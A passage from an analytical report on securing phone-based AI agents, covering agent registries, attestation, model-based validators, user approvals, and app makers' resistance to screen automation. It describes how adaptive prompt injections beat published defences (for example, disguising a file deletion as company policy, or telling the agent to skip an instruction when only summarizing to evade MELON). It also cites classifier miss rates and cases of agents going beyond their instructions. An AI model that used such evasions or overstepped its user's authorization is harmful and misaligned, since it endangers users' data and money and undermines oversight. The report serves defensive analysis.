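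Zou and colleagues describe a similar limitation of system-call checks in their paper on AgentKernel. They compare these checks to network filters that inspect packets but can't recognise a database attack carried in them.

Attestation can still show which rules the phone applies to an agent's actions. Aura's measurement includes the Agent Kernel's settings, so a bank could require settings that block payments to new recipients. This is most useful for fixed rules, because the bank can work out in advance what they will block. If the rule is "ask a language model whether the payment looks safe", attestation shows that the phone will ask but not how the model will answer.

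Hardware-backed signing can also help after a mistake. Aura keeps a record of the user's request, the plan and each agent's actions, and the phone can export a short, signed digest of it. If a user disputed an order, the shop could check whether the record had changed since the phone signed it. The digest would also help establish whether the user, the planner or the shop's own agent had caused the order.

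### One registry or several

Aura's registry decides which agents get cards, how much each may do and when to revoke them. Zou and colleagues expect operating-system vendors, phone makers and other stakeholders to run it. A phone maker could use that position to delay a competitor's agent. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could issue any agent a card with a very high ceiling. Because the root keys are part of each phone's boot chain, replacing them would probably require a system update for every phone.

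Each identifier covers a developer, an app and a user account, so the registry could also reveal who installs which agent unless it hides the account.

A defender can reply that phone makers already have much of this power. They sign their own agents to give them privileges that no downloaded app can get, and Google keeps the list of agents allowed to operate other apps. A registry at least provides one place to revoke a hostile agent on every phone. A stolen signing key wouldn't give an attacker complete control, because the Agent Kernel would still suspend sensitive calls and might prompt the user.

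Several registries could share the power. Zou and colleagues mention a federated registry as an option but don't say how many of its members must approve a card. If a card needs signatures from k of n registries, an attacker has to compromise k of them to forge one, and a developer is shut out only if at least n − k + 1 of them refuse to sign.

| Rule | Registries needed to forge a card | Registries needed to shut out a developer |
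|---|---|---|
| One registry | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

The two-of-three rule is more secure than a single registry and makes it harder to exclude a competitor, provided the registries are independent. If three phone makers ran them, the makers might share an interest in excluding the same competitor, and if they all used the same software, one flaw could compromise all three registries. Accepting any one registry's approval is the most open rule, but the system is then only as safe as its weakest registry.

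Federation would also need common policies and fast revocation, since a card that one registry cancelled might remain valid at another. Someone would still have to decide which registries could join. Android has so far let users install apps from outside Google's store, but under Aura an agent without a card from an approved registry couldn't work, even if the phone's owner had written it.

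## Whether model-based checks and user approval can enforce security

Attestation can show that a phone is running the right software, but not whether the user wanted a particular text message sent. Every design has to compare actions with what the user asked for at some point, and either a second language model or the user can make that comparison. Researchers have measured how often each makes mistakes, though mostly for coding agents and rarely for phones.

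### How Aura's validator works

Aura's Agent Kernel suspends sensitive calls. Those that pass its fixed checks go to the validator, a language model that Zou and colleagues give three inputs:

(I_user, C_hist, A_req)

The validator receives the user's original request, the task history and the proposed action with its details. It then returns one of two verdicts. A *direct pass* lets the action proceed, as when the user says "Call Mom" and the agent calls her. *User confirmation* holds the action and asks the user.

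Neither verdict is a refusal, but the validator itself stopped at least two actions in the evaluation. It blocked the forwarding of a passcode, and it rejected a harmless action, which made Aura fail one of its 35 routine tasks. One failure is too few to estimate a rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 15%.

The optional faster mode lets repeated operations run before their check is complete. When an operation passes its check directly, the agent receives a *trust token* for that type of operation. The token doesn't specify a recipient, so after a text to Anna passes, the agent could send a text to a stranger before its check is complete.

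Aura also relies on a model's judgement earlier, when it assembles the planner's prompt:

C_total = P_sys ⊕ T_user(I_input) ⊕ T_agent(R_result) ⊕ T_history(H) ⊕ P_reinforce

The symbol ⊕ joins pieces of text, and each T wraps one source in its own labels. The prompt opens with P_sys, the instructions to treat anything labelled as an app's reply as data. It ends with P_reinforce, which repeats the warning because models tend to give extra weight to the last text in their input. Li and colleagues conclude that rules written in a prompt meet none of the requirements for a reference monitor, because text can get around them and nobody can verify that the model will follow them.

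### What fixed rules can't express

Defenders of model-based checks reply that many of the rules people care about depend on meaning. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find what share the agent's built-in permission controls could enforce. An automatic classifier put the share at 16.6%, and human annotators supported a lower figure. For rules about authorization and approval, the classifier's estimate was 6.9%. A permission pattern can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because it doesn't inspect the content being committed.

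Claude Code's *auto mode* is the best-documented model-based check. It replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, and it has been the default on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't talk the classifier into allowing a bad action, and instructions injected into a web page never reach the classifier.

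Aura's validator differs here because it reads the task's history, which can include text from strangers. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in coding agents, where a model-based permission monitor received text the agent controlled.

In the grocery example, a classifier like Anthropic's would see a request to order food, followed by a text containing a six-digit code to an unfamiliar number. It could flag the text without reading the stranger's message. But it would have trouble with "do whatever Anna asks for in her message", because it couldn't see her message. It would also have missed the passcode that Aura's validator caught, since the ban on sending it was in the memo. Designers have to choose between a check that reads content an attacker can write and one that lacks part of the context.

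The check has to judge whether the user has authorized an action as well as whether the action is dangerous. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested models on pairs of cases in which the right answer depended on what the user had authorized. Qwen3.5-9B judged both cases correctly in 4 of 24 pairs, a model called Safeguard in 20, and Qwen3.5-27B in 23. This is a problem for phone makers, because even the smaller Qwen model is demanding for a phone, and sending every action to a larger model in the cloud adds delay and reduces privacy.

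### Attacks designed for the defence

Developers usually test a defence with a fixed collection of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Their software tried a wording, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

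Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The table shows results for defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark off text in the prompt, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model to ignore injections | 96% |
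| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Have a separate model screen the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Have a separate model screen the text | 71% |
| MELON | Run the agent again without the user's request and compare its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The first row matters most for Aura, whose prompt combines both techniques. Against fixed attacks, their failure rate had been as low as 1%.

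The screening models failed because an effective injection needn't look hostile. One successful attack presented deleting a tracking file as the way company policy required the agent to log each calendar change. A detector strict enough to catch that sentence would also block many genuine office emails. Of these defenses, MELON comes closest to checking actions. The attackers beat it by adding that the agent should ignore the instruction if it was only summarizing, which is the task MELON gives the agent in its second run.

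These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see the screening models' confidence scores, advantages that the stranger in the group chat would lack. Still, an attacker can buy the same phone and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but only as one part of a defence.

### Results for 2026 models

Models have become much harder to trick since then. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July 2026 results from a benchmark of prompt injections hidden in content. A single attempt succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

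Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can easily send another message. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives earlier figures for a model that attackers got past 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in 100 would have succeeded over 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). So the model resisted some attacks fairly consistently, but an attacker who made up to 100 attempts usually got through.

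Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.8, described in the model's system card, adaptive attacks in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, and in 2.09% with extra safeguards. Without safeguards, the model did much worse in a browser, which is more like screen automation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says the Opus 5 system card reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The article also cites OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

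Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode on 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier helped. The attacks had also been tuned to an older model, Opus 4.7, making this the kind of fixed test that Nasr and colleagues criticize.

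The classifier's miss rate varies widely with the test.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions it allowed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from a study with 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios from server administration | 81% |

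The first four figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product. The last comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a report on an outside stress test. Many of the risky actions in that test were file edits, which auto mode allows inside a project without running the classifier. A phone maker that exempted some operations from checks for speed would create the same kind of gap.

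In most of the 17% of misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

### What users notice before they approve

Research on Android has shown that people pay little attention to permission screens. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, and that 3% of people in an online survey answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Android later began asking for important permissions when an app needs them. In a 2015 field study by Primal Wijesekera and colleagues, participants who were shown what their apps had accessed, and when, wanted to block over a third of it, which suggested that context helps.

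Coding agents ask for permission more often than apps do. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its August 2026 figures. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rates don't prove that users were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions now start with the prompts switched off.

The study with paid testers measured attention directly by replacing the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a phone's owner would. Anthropic uses the study to argue for auto mode, which it sells as part of Claude Code, but it still recommends that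 people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented, perhaps partly because people often disagree with a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, a phone could ask the user to approve "get the list, order the items, deliver them home" once, and then require the agent to follow that plan. This works best if the planner must finish the plan before reading the stranger's message. The user would still need to see the final items and the price.

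### Buttons and displays that the agent can't control

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong thing if an attacker controls what the screen shows. A *trusted path* is a connection between the user and the system that other software can't imitate or interfere with.

Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed *user-driven access control* in 2012. An app that needs the camera includes a camera button in its page, but the operating system draws the button and prevents anything from covering it. When the user presses the button, the system allows the app to take one photo. The user doesn't have to answer a separate question, because pressing the button is already part of taking a photo.

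The system would have to distinguish the user's touch from a tap injected by the agent, or the agent could grant itself permission. The design therefore suits steps the user performs in person, such as pressing a system-drawn button labeled "Order for €42", but doesn't help with steps the agent carries out in the background.

Android Protected Confirmation, which Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018, gives a remote service evidence of the user's decision. A payment would work like this:

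1. The bank's app creates a signing key in the trusted execution environment. The key signs only text that the user has confirmed, and the phone attests this to the bank.
2. The app submits the text of the payment together with a one-time value from the bank.
3. The trusted execution environment takes over the display and shows the text.
4. The user presses a physical button, and the environment signs the text and the one-time value.
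5. The bank checks the signature and makes exactly the payment described in the text.

An agent can't complete the fourth step, even if it controls every app on the phone. If a hostile app submits misleading text, the bank still follows the text the user saw. But the feature remains optional for phone makers, so an app has to check whether the phone supports it and use another method if it doesn't. The feature also can't ensure that the user reads the text carefully.

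Gemini's confirmation before a purchase is weaker, because Gemini's own model decides when to ask.

### Approvals that leave something out

A user's confirmation can also be genuine but not cover everything the approved action does. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used coding agents and test programs to compare the record of what someone had approved with what then happened. In one case, the approved command installed a software package, and the installation started a second script that changed a file that wasn't in the record.

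Of 111 records, 40 omitted at least one type of effect that occurred. Adding general knowledge of what such commands do reduced this to 17, and reading the project's configuration reduced it to 13. Many of the cases were constructed for the benchmark, so 40 in 111 isn't an estimate of how often such omissions happen in practice.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues also prove that a better decision-maker can't solve the problem without better information. Suppose a confirmation card says "Place order" whether the shop charges once or starts a weekly subscription, and the user wants only the single order. The card is identical in both cases, so any rule that sees only the card must approve both with the same probability p. Its chances of being right are

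single order: p
subscription: 1 − p

They add up to 1, so the rule can't be certain to get both right. This applies to users, fixed rules and language models.

Their remedy is to predict the effects before asking for approval and to store the prediction with the decision. In 17 test workflows, this cut the number of unrecorded effects from 10 to 3. Their method distinguishes six broad types of effect, such as changing a file or using the network, so it would record that a message left the phone but not who received it.

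*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft, found related problems in Claude Code without any attacker. The user had approved one exact command, which saved a set of changes to a project. In 9 of 20 runs, an automatic script in the project added another change that the user hadn't meant to include. Wang then built a signed token that ties an approval to one agent, session, tool and set of arguments. The token stopped a helper agent from using its parent's approval and prevented the reuse of an approval in another session. It made no significant difference to how often the extra change was added, because the command was exactly the one the user had approved.

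Declared functions could have the same weakness on a phone. If the grocery app's "place order" function also shares the user's address with advertisers, a token for "place order" also allows that. The system can prevent this only by also restricting what the app does afterwards.

### A worked example with a million phones

Even a low error rate causes many false alarms if harmful actions are rare. If a million people each use a phone agent that takes 100 checked actions a day, and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, there are 100 million checked actions a day, of which 10,000 are harmful.

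For the classifier, take Anthropic's figures for auto mode: it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use and missed 17% of the real cases in which the agent went too far. A phone agent might do better or worse. Each day, the classifier would then

- catch 83% of 10,000 harmful actions, or 8,300, and miss 1,700;
- raise a false alarm for 0.4% of 99,990,000 harmless actions, or 399,960.

The probability that an alarm is genuine is

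8,300 / (8,300 + 399,960) ≈ 2%

Each user would get a false alarm about every two and a half days and see about 49 alarms for each genuine one. The outcome depends on how the phone responds to an alarm.

| Response | Harmful actions carried out per day | Harmless actions interrupted per day |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10,000 | 0 |
| The phone blocks whatever the classifier flags | 1,700 | 399,960 |
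| The phone asks the user, who rejects 13.6% of harmful actions | 8,871 | 399,960 |
| The phone asks the user about every action, and the user rejects 5% of harmful ones | 9,500 | 99,990,000 |

The third row is close to Aura's design, in which the validator passes doubtful actions to the user. On these assumptions, the user would approve most of the attacks that the model had caught. People may pay more attention to a rare warning than to the prompts in Anthropic's study, so they could approve considerably fewer. Blocking stops more attacks but also makes hundreds of thousands of harmless actions fail. To reduce the disruption, auto mode tells the agent about the block so that it can find a safer way or ask the user directly. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode falls back to manual approvals.

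The calculation also assumes that the classifier's mistakes are random. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past the classifier can send it to every phone running the same model, and the miss rate for that message could be close to 100%.

Fixed rules reduce the number of actions that need judgement. Suppose they allow 90% of harmless actions, such as searching a shop's catalogue, without using the classifier, while all harmful actions still reach it. False alarms then fall to about 40,000 a day, or one per user every 25 days, and about 17% of alarms are genuine, even though the model has not improved.

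### Which decisions fixed rules can make

The designs differ in how much they can settle this way.

| Design | Fixed rules can decide | A model or the user still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Aura | Whether the agent is registered, whether the operation is within its ceiling and which servers it may contact | Whether a permitted text or payment fits the request |
| Extended Android and iOS | Which agent may use which app, and whether a function is enabled | Which calls the task needs, and when to stop before a purchase |
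| Planner separated from data | Whether untrusted text influenced a step, and who may receive the data | Whether to allow an exception, and whether the values make sense |
| Capabilities, as in AgenticOS | Which operation, at which shop, how often and up to what price | Which permissions the task should include |

For the grocery order, tokens like those in AgenticOS could handle nearly all the security decisions, and nobody would have to judge whether to forward the code. A model could flag the twelve bottles of champagne, and the user would confirm the items and total on a display that the agent can't alter.

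The request "Deal with my unread messages" leaves much more to judgement, because the agent must read many conversations and reply to some. Fixed rules could still keep verification codes out of every reply and hold back messages to new numbers. Within those limits, a model would have to judge whether each reply fits the conversation, and the phone could ask the user only about replies that reveal something private or commit the user to something.

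## Whether apps will open themselves to agents

Aura, AgenticOS and Android's AppFunctions all depend on app makers to provide the actions an agent may call. Screen automation lets an agent tap through an app without the developer's agreement. But developers can block screenshots, log users out or tell the agent's maker to stay away, and since December 2025 the developers of many large apps have done so.

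Their motives are hard to separate. A shopping app that keeps agents out protects its customers' accounts, but it also protects its advertising income.

### China's large apps and the Doubao phone

The clearest test so far began on December 1, 2025, when ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153 with a preview of ByteDance's AI agent, Doubao. From the next day, Tencent's messaging app WeChat logged out some users who had let Doubao operate it. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that WeChat's error message mentioned an abnormal login environment and that banking apps also reportedly blocked the agent. The shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay showed users security prompts, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025).

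According to a chronology by the Chinese outlet Shenlan Caijing, WeChat said that it had taken no special action against Doubao and that the agent had probably triggered its existing security checks. That is plausible, since such checks can mistake agents for malware. ByteDance quickly backed down and on December 3 withdrew Doubao's ability to operate WeChat. Two days later it announced limits on the agent in finance, games and schemes that reward users for activity.

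Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, then called it extremely unsafe and irresponsible to send a phone's screen to the cloud, according to World Journal's *AI權限爭議後 豆包新款手機下季亮相*. ByteDance answered that it does not store the screen data or train models on it.

ByteDance released a consumer version in September 2026, together with rules that let developers forbid all screen automation or, as the *Beijing News* explains, only certain operations, such as screenshots or simulated input. Wan reports in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* that the default changed after the first 30 days. Until then, Doubao in principle didn't operate an outside app unless its developer had agreed. Since October 14, ByteDance has been giving Doubao access to apps whose developers haven't refused, in stages according to risk.

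Press reports on October 14 counted between 151 and 155 apps that refused the agent, including 66 linked to Tencent, 23 linked to Alibaba, and the AI assistants DeepSeek and Kimi. A week later the list had grown to 166, as Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* reports, and ByteDance had itself restricted the agent in banking, payment and credit apps. People can still use all these apps by hand.

Tencent and Alibaba gave no reasons for the October refusals, but Lü (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests several. Messaging apps hold private conversations, shops and banks worry about who is liable for a mistaken payment, and game makers have to stop cheating. DeepSeek and Kimi have their own users to keep, so competition is their more likely motive.

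A refusal can also affect people who aren't using the agent. Players of Tencent's game Honor of Kings reported that the game logged them out on ByteDance's new phone. World Journal's *搭載豆包手機助手 NaviX Ultra玩「王者榮耀」遭無預警封號 官方致歉* describes a test in which a reporter received a one-minute ban for using an outside tool, although screen automation was off. Tencent said it was investigating. An agent identity card like Aura's might have prevented the mistake, but it would also make agents easier to block.

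Many of these companies refuse agents that use their apps' screens on terms the companies didn't set, but accept agents that connect in other ways. The delivery company Meituan doesn't let Doubao operate its app, yet it was among the first testers when WeChat let developers open their services to WeChat's own AI in June, according to United Daily News's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*. Alibaba's map app, Amap, also refuses Doubao, but users can connect it to Xiaodou, an assistant that ByteDance opened for public testing on November 24, as United Daily News's *字節跳動推出小豆搶奪個人AI入口* reports.

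Chinese regulation is moving the same way. Yesky reported on November 7 that the industry ministry had told app stores to have developers declare by electronic signature whether agents may call their apps. Under the ministry's notice, nobody may force such a call without the developer's consent. If the notice covers screen automation, Doubao can no longer assume it may operate an app just because the developer hasn't objected.

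### Signal's protections and demands

Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a non-profit foundation, has no advertising revenue to protect. On November 20, 2026, its president, Meredith Whittaker, announced measures against the AI assistants in phones and computers. Encryption protects a message as it travels between phones, but the app has to decrypt the message to display it. An assistant that reads the screen can then copy the text to its own database or a remote server, where Signal has no control over it.

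| System | Signal's protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 27 | Blocks screenshots inside the app by default | The user can switch it off |
| Android | Turns on its screen security when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen | Works only if Signal detects the assistant |
| macOS 27 | None that Signal can apply itself; it advises users to add it to Siri's list of excluded apps | Signal can't reliably block screenshots |

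Signal could have blocked all screenshots on Android too. But on many manufacturers' phones, an app that blocks screenshots can't reliably detect attempts to take them, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Signal wanted to avoid the harm to ordinary use. On the Mac, Apple's remaining tools protect only streaming and copy-protected media, according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*.

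None of these measures stops an agent from reading files or notifications. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* adds that they don't help if the other person in the conversation has switched the protection off.

Reuters had demonstrated the problem with notifications a few days earlier. Together with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, it tested Meta's assistant, Muse. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, Muse read Signal messages on Android through its permission to see notifications, and on a Mac through accessibility and screenshot tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Meta replied that Muse could reach other apps only through permissions users had explicitly granted.

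Signal wants three things from Apple, Google and Microsoft:

- A documented way for an app to opt out of AI access to its screens, files, notifications and programming interfaces without losing its main functions. FLAG_SECURE doesn't meet this demand, because it also stops users from taking screenshots.
- Clear documentation of how agents obtain and process data. Signal's developers spent months working this out for themselves, as Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026) reports.
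- Tools to restrict outside agents, such as Muse, that use accessibility permissions.

Signal thinks confidential computing, such as Apple's and Google's attested servers, is not enough because the platform company still decides which guarantees to give. Those guarantees can change, as Google's plan to add long-term memory to Private AI Compute shows. Signal promises its users privacy, but its ability to keep that promise would depend on a server controlled by Google or Apple.

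Apple has responded in part. A test version of macOS released on November 16 separates accessibility access from broader control of the computer, though permissions granted earlier remain valid. Apple also lets users exclude individual apps from Siri. Realtid's *Signal stänger ute Siri och Gemini* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed this in October but found Google's controls hard to understand. Google pointed out that users must deliberately grant access to notifications. Both companies are talking to Signal, which calls itself "cautiously optimistic", but neither has agreed to the opt-out Signal wants.

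### The case against giving apps a veto

A user can hand their phone to a friend and ask the friend to read a message and order groceries. The account, the money and the address belong to the user, so it isn't obvious why the grocery company should be able to forbid them from asking software to do the same.

Assistive tools strengthen the objection, because screen readers and some agents use the same accessibility services. If an app could block agents from these services, it might also block a blind customer's screen reader, unless the operating system could reliably tell the two apart. Telling them apart will become harder as assistive tools start to use language models. People who have trouble using a touchscreen may also benefit the most from an agent that can use it for them.

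An opt-out can also protect a company from competition. In July 2025, Whittaker herself gave the example of Spotify, which she said wouldn't want an agent to expose the data behind its recommendations and advertising to other companies (Observer, *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.'s Privacy Threat*, 2025). A few months earlier, Meta had reportedly used Apple's existing opt-out to keep Apple Intelligence out of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Tom's Guide's *Meta has reportedly blocked Apple Intelligence in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* found that even Apple's writing tools were missing from Instagram. Meta gave no reason, but it was promoting its own AI assistant.

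Apps that refuse to open themselves to agents may make agents less safe. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews reports that the agent Pickle takes users' names and passwords for shopping and government sites, because South Korea has no system for identifying agents or delegating limited rights to them. An agent with a user's password can do far more than one limited to a single declared function.

Signal's best reply is that a conversation involves more than one person. A user can accept an agent's risks for themselves but not for the friend who wrote to them in confidence. The friend already has to trust the user not to forward the message, but an agent can copy every conversation without anyone deciding to share it. Letting developers block agents also fits Android's security model, which requires the developer's consent.

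This reply works much better for messages than for grocery orders. An order mainly affects the customer and the shop, and the shop can ask for confirmation before taking payment. A single opt-out covering every kind of access would treat both cases alike. Rules for individual pages and operations, like those in ByteDance's protocol, could protect private conversations while still letting an agent search a shop's catalogue.

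### What would make opening pay

Zou and colleagues accept that large apps resist screen automation partly because it bypasses their advertisements and recommendations. They expect Aura to help bring about an "Agent Economy", in which apps compete to fulfil users' requests rather than for their time.

Suppose a shop earns a €2 commission and €1 from advertising on each order. If s orders move from people to agents, which ignore the adverts, the shop loses €1 on each. If agents also bring g additional orders, each worth €2, opening pays when

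2g > s

If 300 orders move to agents, the shop therefore needs more than 150 new ones to profit from opening. But if 200 of those 300 customers would switch to a rival that accepts agents, refusing costs the shop 200 × €3 = €600. Opening costs at most €300, so it's the better choice even without new orders.

This may explain which apps open first. People can easily switch to another taxi or food delivery service, and Google's screen automation started with such apps. World Journal reported in early 2026 that ByteDance had agreed on access with some companies for ride-hailing, delivery and ticket booking. The Chinese AI company StepFun has signed agreements with nearly 100 firms, including Alipay and the travel company Ctrip, according to United Daily News's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」*. WeChat has less to lose by refusing access because users can't take their contacts to a rival,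 so it can negotiate terms. OhmyNews reports that Tencent has agreements with Huawei, Xiaomi, Honor, OPPO and vivo that let the phone makers' agents into WeChat through a channel Tencent controls.

A commission on each completed task could replace some of the lost advertising income. But merchants might also start paying the agent's maker for a good position in the agent's rankings, as Wan suggests. The maker would then have the power over rankings that shopping apps have today, and ByteDance would be hard to trust with that power because it sells advertising itself.

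If apps compete to be chosen by an agent, that would also create a security problem. The planner chooses a function partly based on the description its developer wrote, so even honest companies would have a reason to make their descriptions as persuasive as possible. A system that lets apps compete would need to restrict what developers can write in these descriptions, or compare offers by fixed fields such as price and delivery time.

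### How far declared functions have spread

Few Android apps seem to offer declared functions, apart from those made by Google and the phone makers. The Italian site TecnoAndroid wrote in September 2026 that almost no developer had built any, though it gave no count. The technology is still experimental and Gemini's use of outside functions is limited, so developers have little reason to build them yet.

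Permission to call other apps' functions is just as rare. According to TecnoAndroid, in practice only Google's own software, mainly Gemini, has it. A developer who adds functions today therefore reaches few users, and rival assistants can't help create demand for them.

Apple's App Intents are older and have uses beyond AI agents, which gives developers more reasons to adopt them. There seems to be no public count of the apps that support them, or of how many of those apps offer more than a few simple actions. A total would also be little help in judging security unless it counted actions such as playing a song separately from sending a message or making a payment.

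Developers may hesitate even when the technology is ready. Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* points out that users may stop caring which app completes a task once apps become background services. With AppFunctions, developers also can't accept one company's agent and refuse another's, so they have less control over their apps than Tencent has over WeChat.

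### Rival assistants and the Digital Markets Act

The European Union has decided that Google can't reserve these powers for Gemini. Under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms, Google must give other companies free and effective access to the Android features its own services use. The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what this means for AI assistants and adopted a binding decision on July 16.

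The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features, including AppFunctions and ComputerControl, Android's system for screen automation. Google has to open nearly all of them by August 1, 2027. The think tank Bruegel (2026) makes the economic argument that most people carry one phone, so an assistant that can't work properly on it can't reach them.

Google already restricts which agents may use screen automation, because each new one adds another model that an attacker might trick. TecnoAndroid defends this caution, arguing that an agent could read messages or move money before anyone noticed, and that limits are easier to set before developers and users depend on the feature.

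The Commission accepted part of this argument. For five sensitive features, including AppFunctions and screen automation, Google may require an assistant to meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. Google must publish the final terms by May 1, 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. Google can't set commercial conditions or require the assistant to be the phone's default, so it will probably have to change its rule in Europe that an agent must be the phone's current assistant.

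Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes the outcome from the other side, because Google, or a body it approves, will certify Google's own competitors. Google can also suspend an assistant it believes is harming users. One condition is that the assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which the analysis considers too vague for the Commission to check. In its earlier decision on Apple, the Commission refused to let a platform decide which competitors it trusts. The analysis suggests the Commission may now regard agents as riskier than the headphones and other devices in that case.

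A certifier could avoid the vagueness by setting a maximum success rate for prompt injections and applying it to Gemini as well, provided it tested each assistant with attacks adapted to that assistant. The result would be more credible from independent testers than from Google.

The decision doesn't oblige other companies to write functions. Both the app and the user have to make a task available through AppFunctions. The Commission's description of screen automation mentions only the user's consent, so it doesn't settle whether an app like Signal could refuse a certified assistant.

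### Why a secure phone must also contain screen automation

Tasks that cross several apps need every one of them to cooperate. If a share p of apps offers the necessary functions and a task uses k apps chosen independently, the chance that functions cover the whole task is

pᵏ

If half of all apps offer functions to agents, and each app adopts them independently, the chance that all three apps needed for a task do so is 12.5%. If 90% of apps offer them, the chance is about 73%. Popular apps may adopt functions sooner than others, but large apps also have the strongest reasons to refuse.

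A phone maker could limit its agent to apps that offer functions for agents to call. This would be safest, but it would make the agent much less useful. Users might then install another agent that works through accessibility services and bypasses the new checks. A secure system therefore needs a controlled way for its agent to use apps that don't offer such functions.

| The app's position | How the agent uses it | Main control |
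|---|---|---|
| Offers functions | Structured calls | The system checks each call and its data |
| Says nothing | Screen automation in a separate session | The system limits which apps the agent can open and treats everything on screen as untrusted |
| Refuses | The user performs the step | The agent gets no access |

Agents should not be able to use screen automation to get around an app's limits. If a bank offers agents a function for checking balances but none for payments, an agent that can also tap through the bank's app can still make payments. The operating system should therefore switch off screen automation wherever an app has declared limits. However, a shop could then offer one useless function just to keep agents off its screens. Limits on individual pages and operations would reduce that problem, but software outside the agent's model has to enforce them, or an injected instruction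 could make the agent ignore them.

Even in a contained session, the system can't determine what a tap will do. So the user would have to take over for payments, messages to new contacts and other steps that are hard to reverse, or the app itself would have to ask for confirmation.

In the grocery example, if the group chat's app blocks agents, the user has to copy the shopping list and paste it into the request, and may include the stranger's extra line. A planner like CaMeL's would then treat that line as a trusted part of the user's request. To prevent this, the clipboard would have to record which app the text came from, and the agent would have to treat pasted text as untrusted even though the user supplied it.
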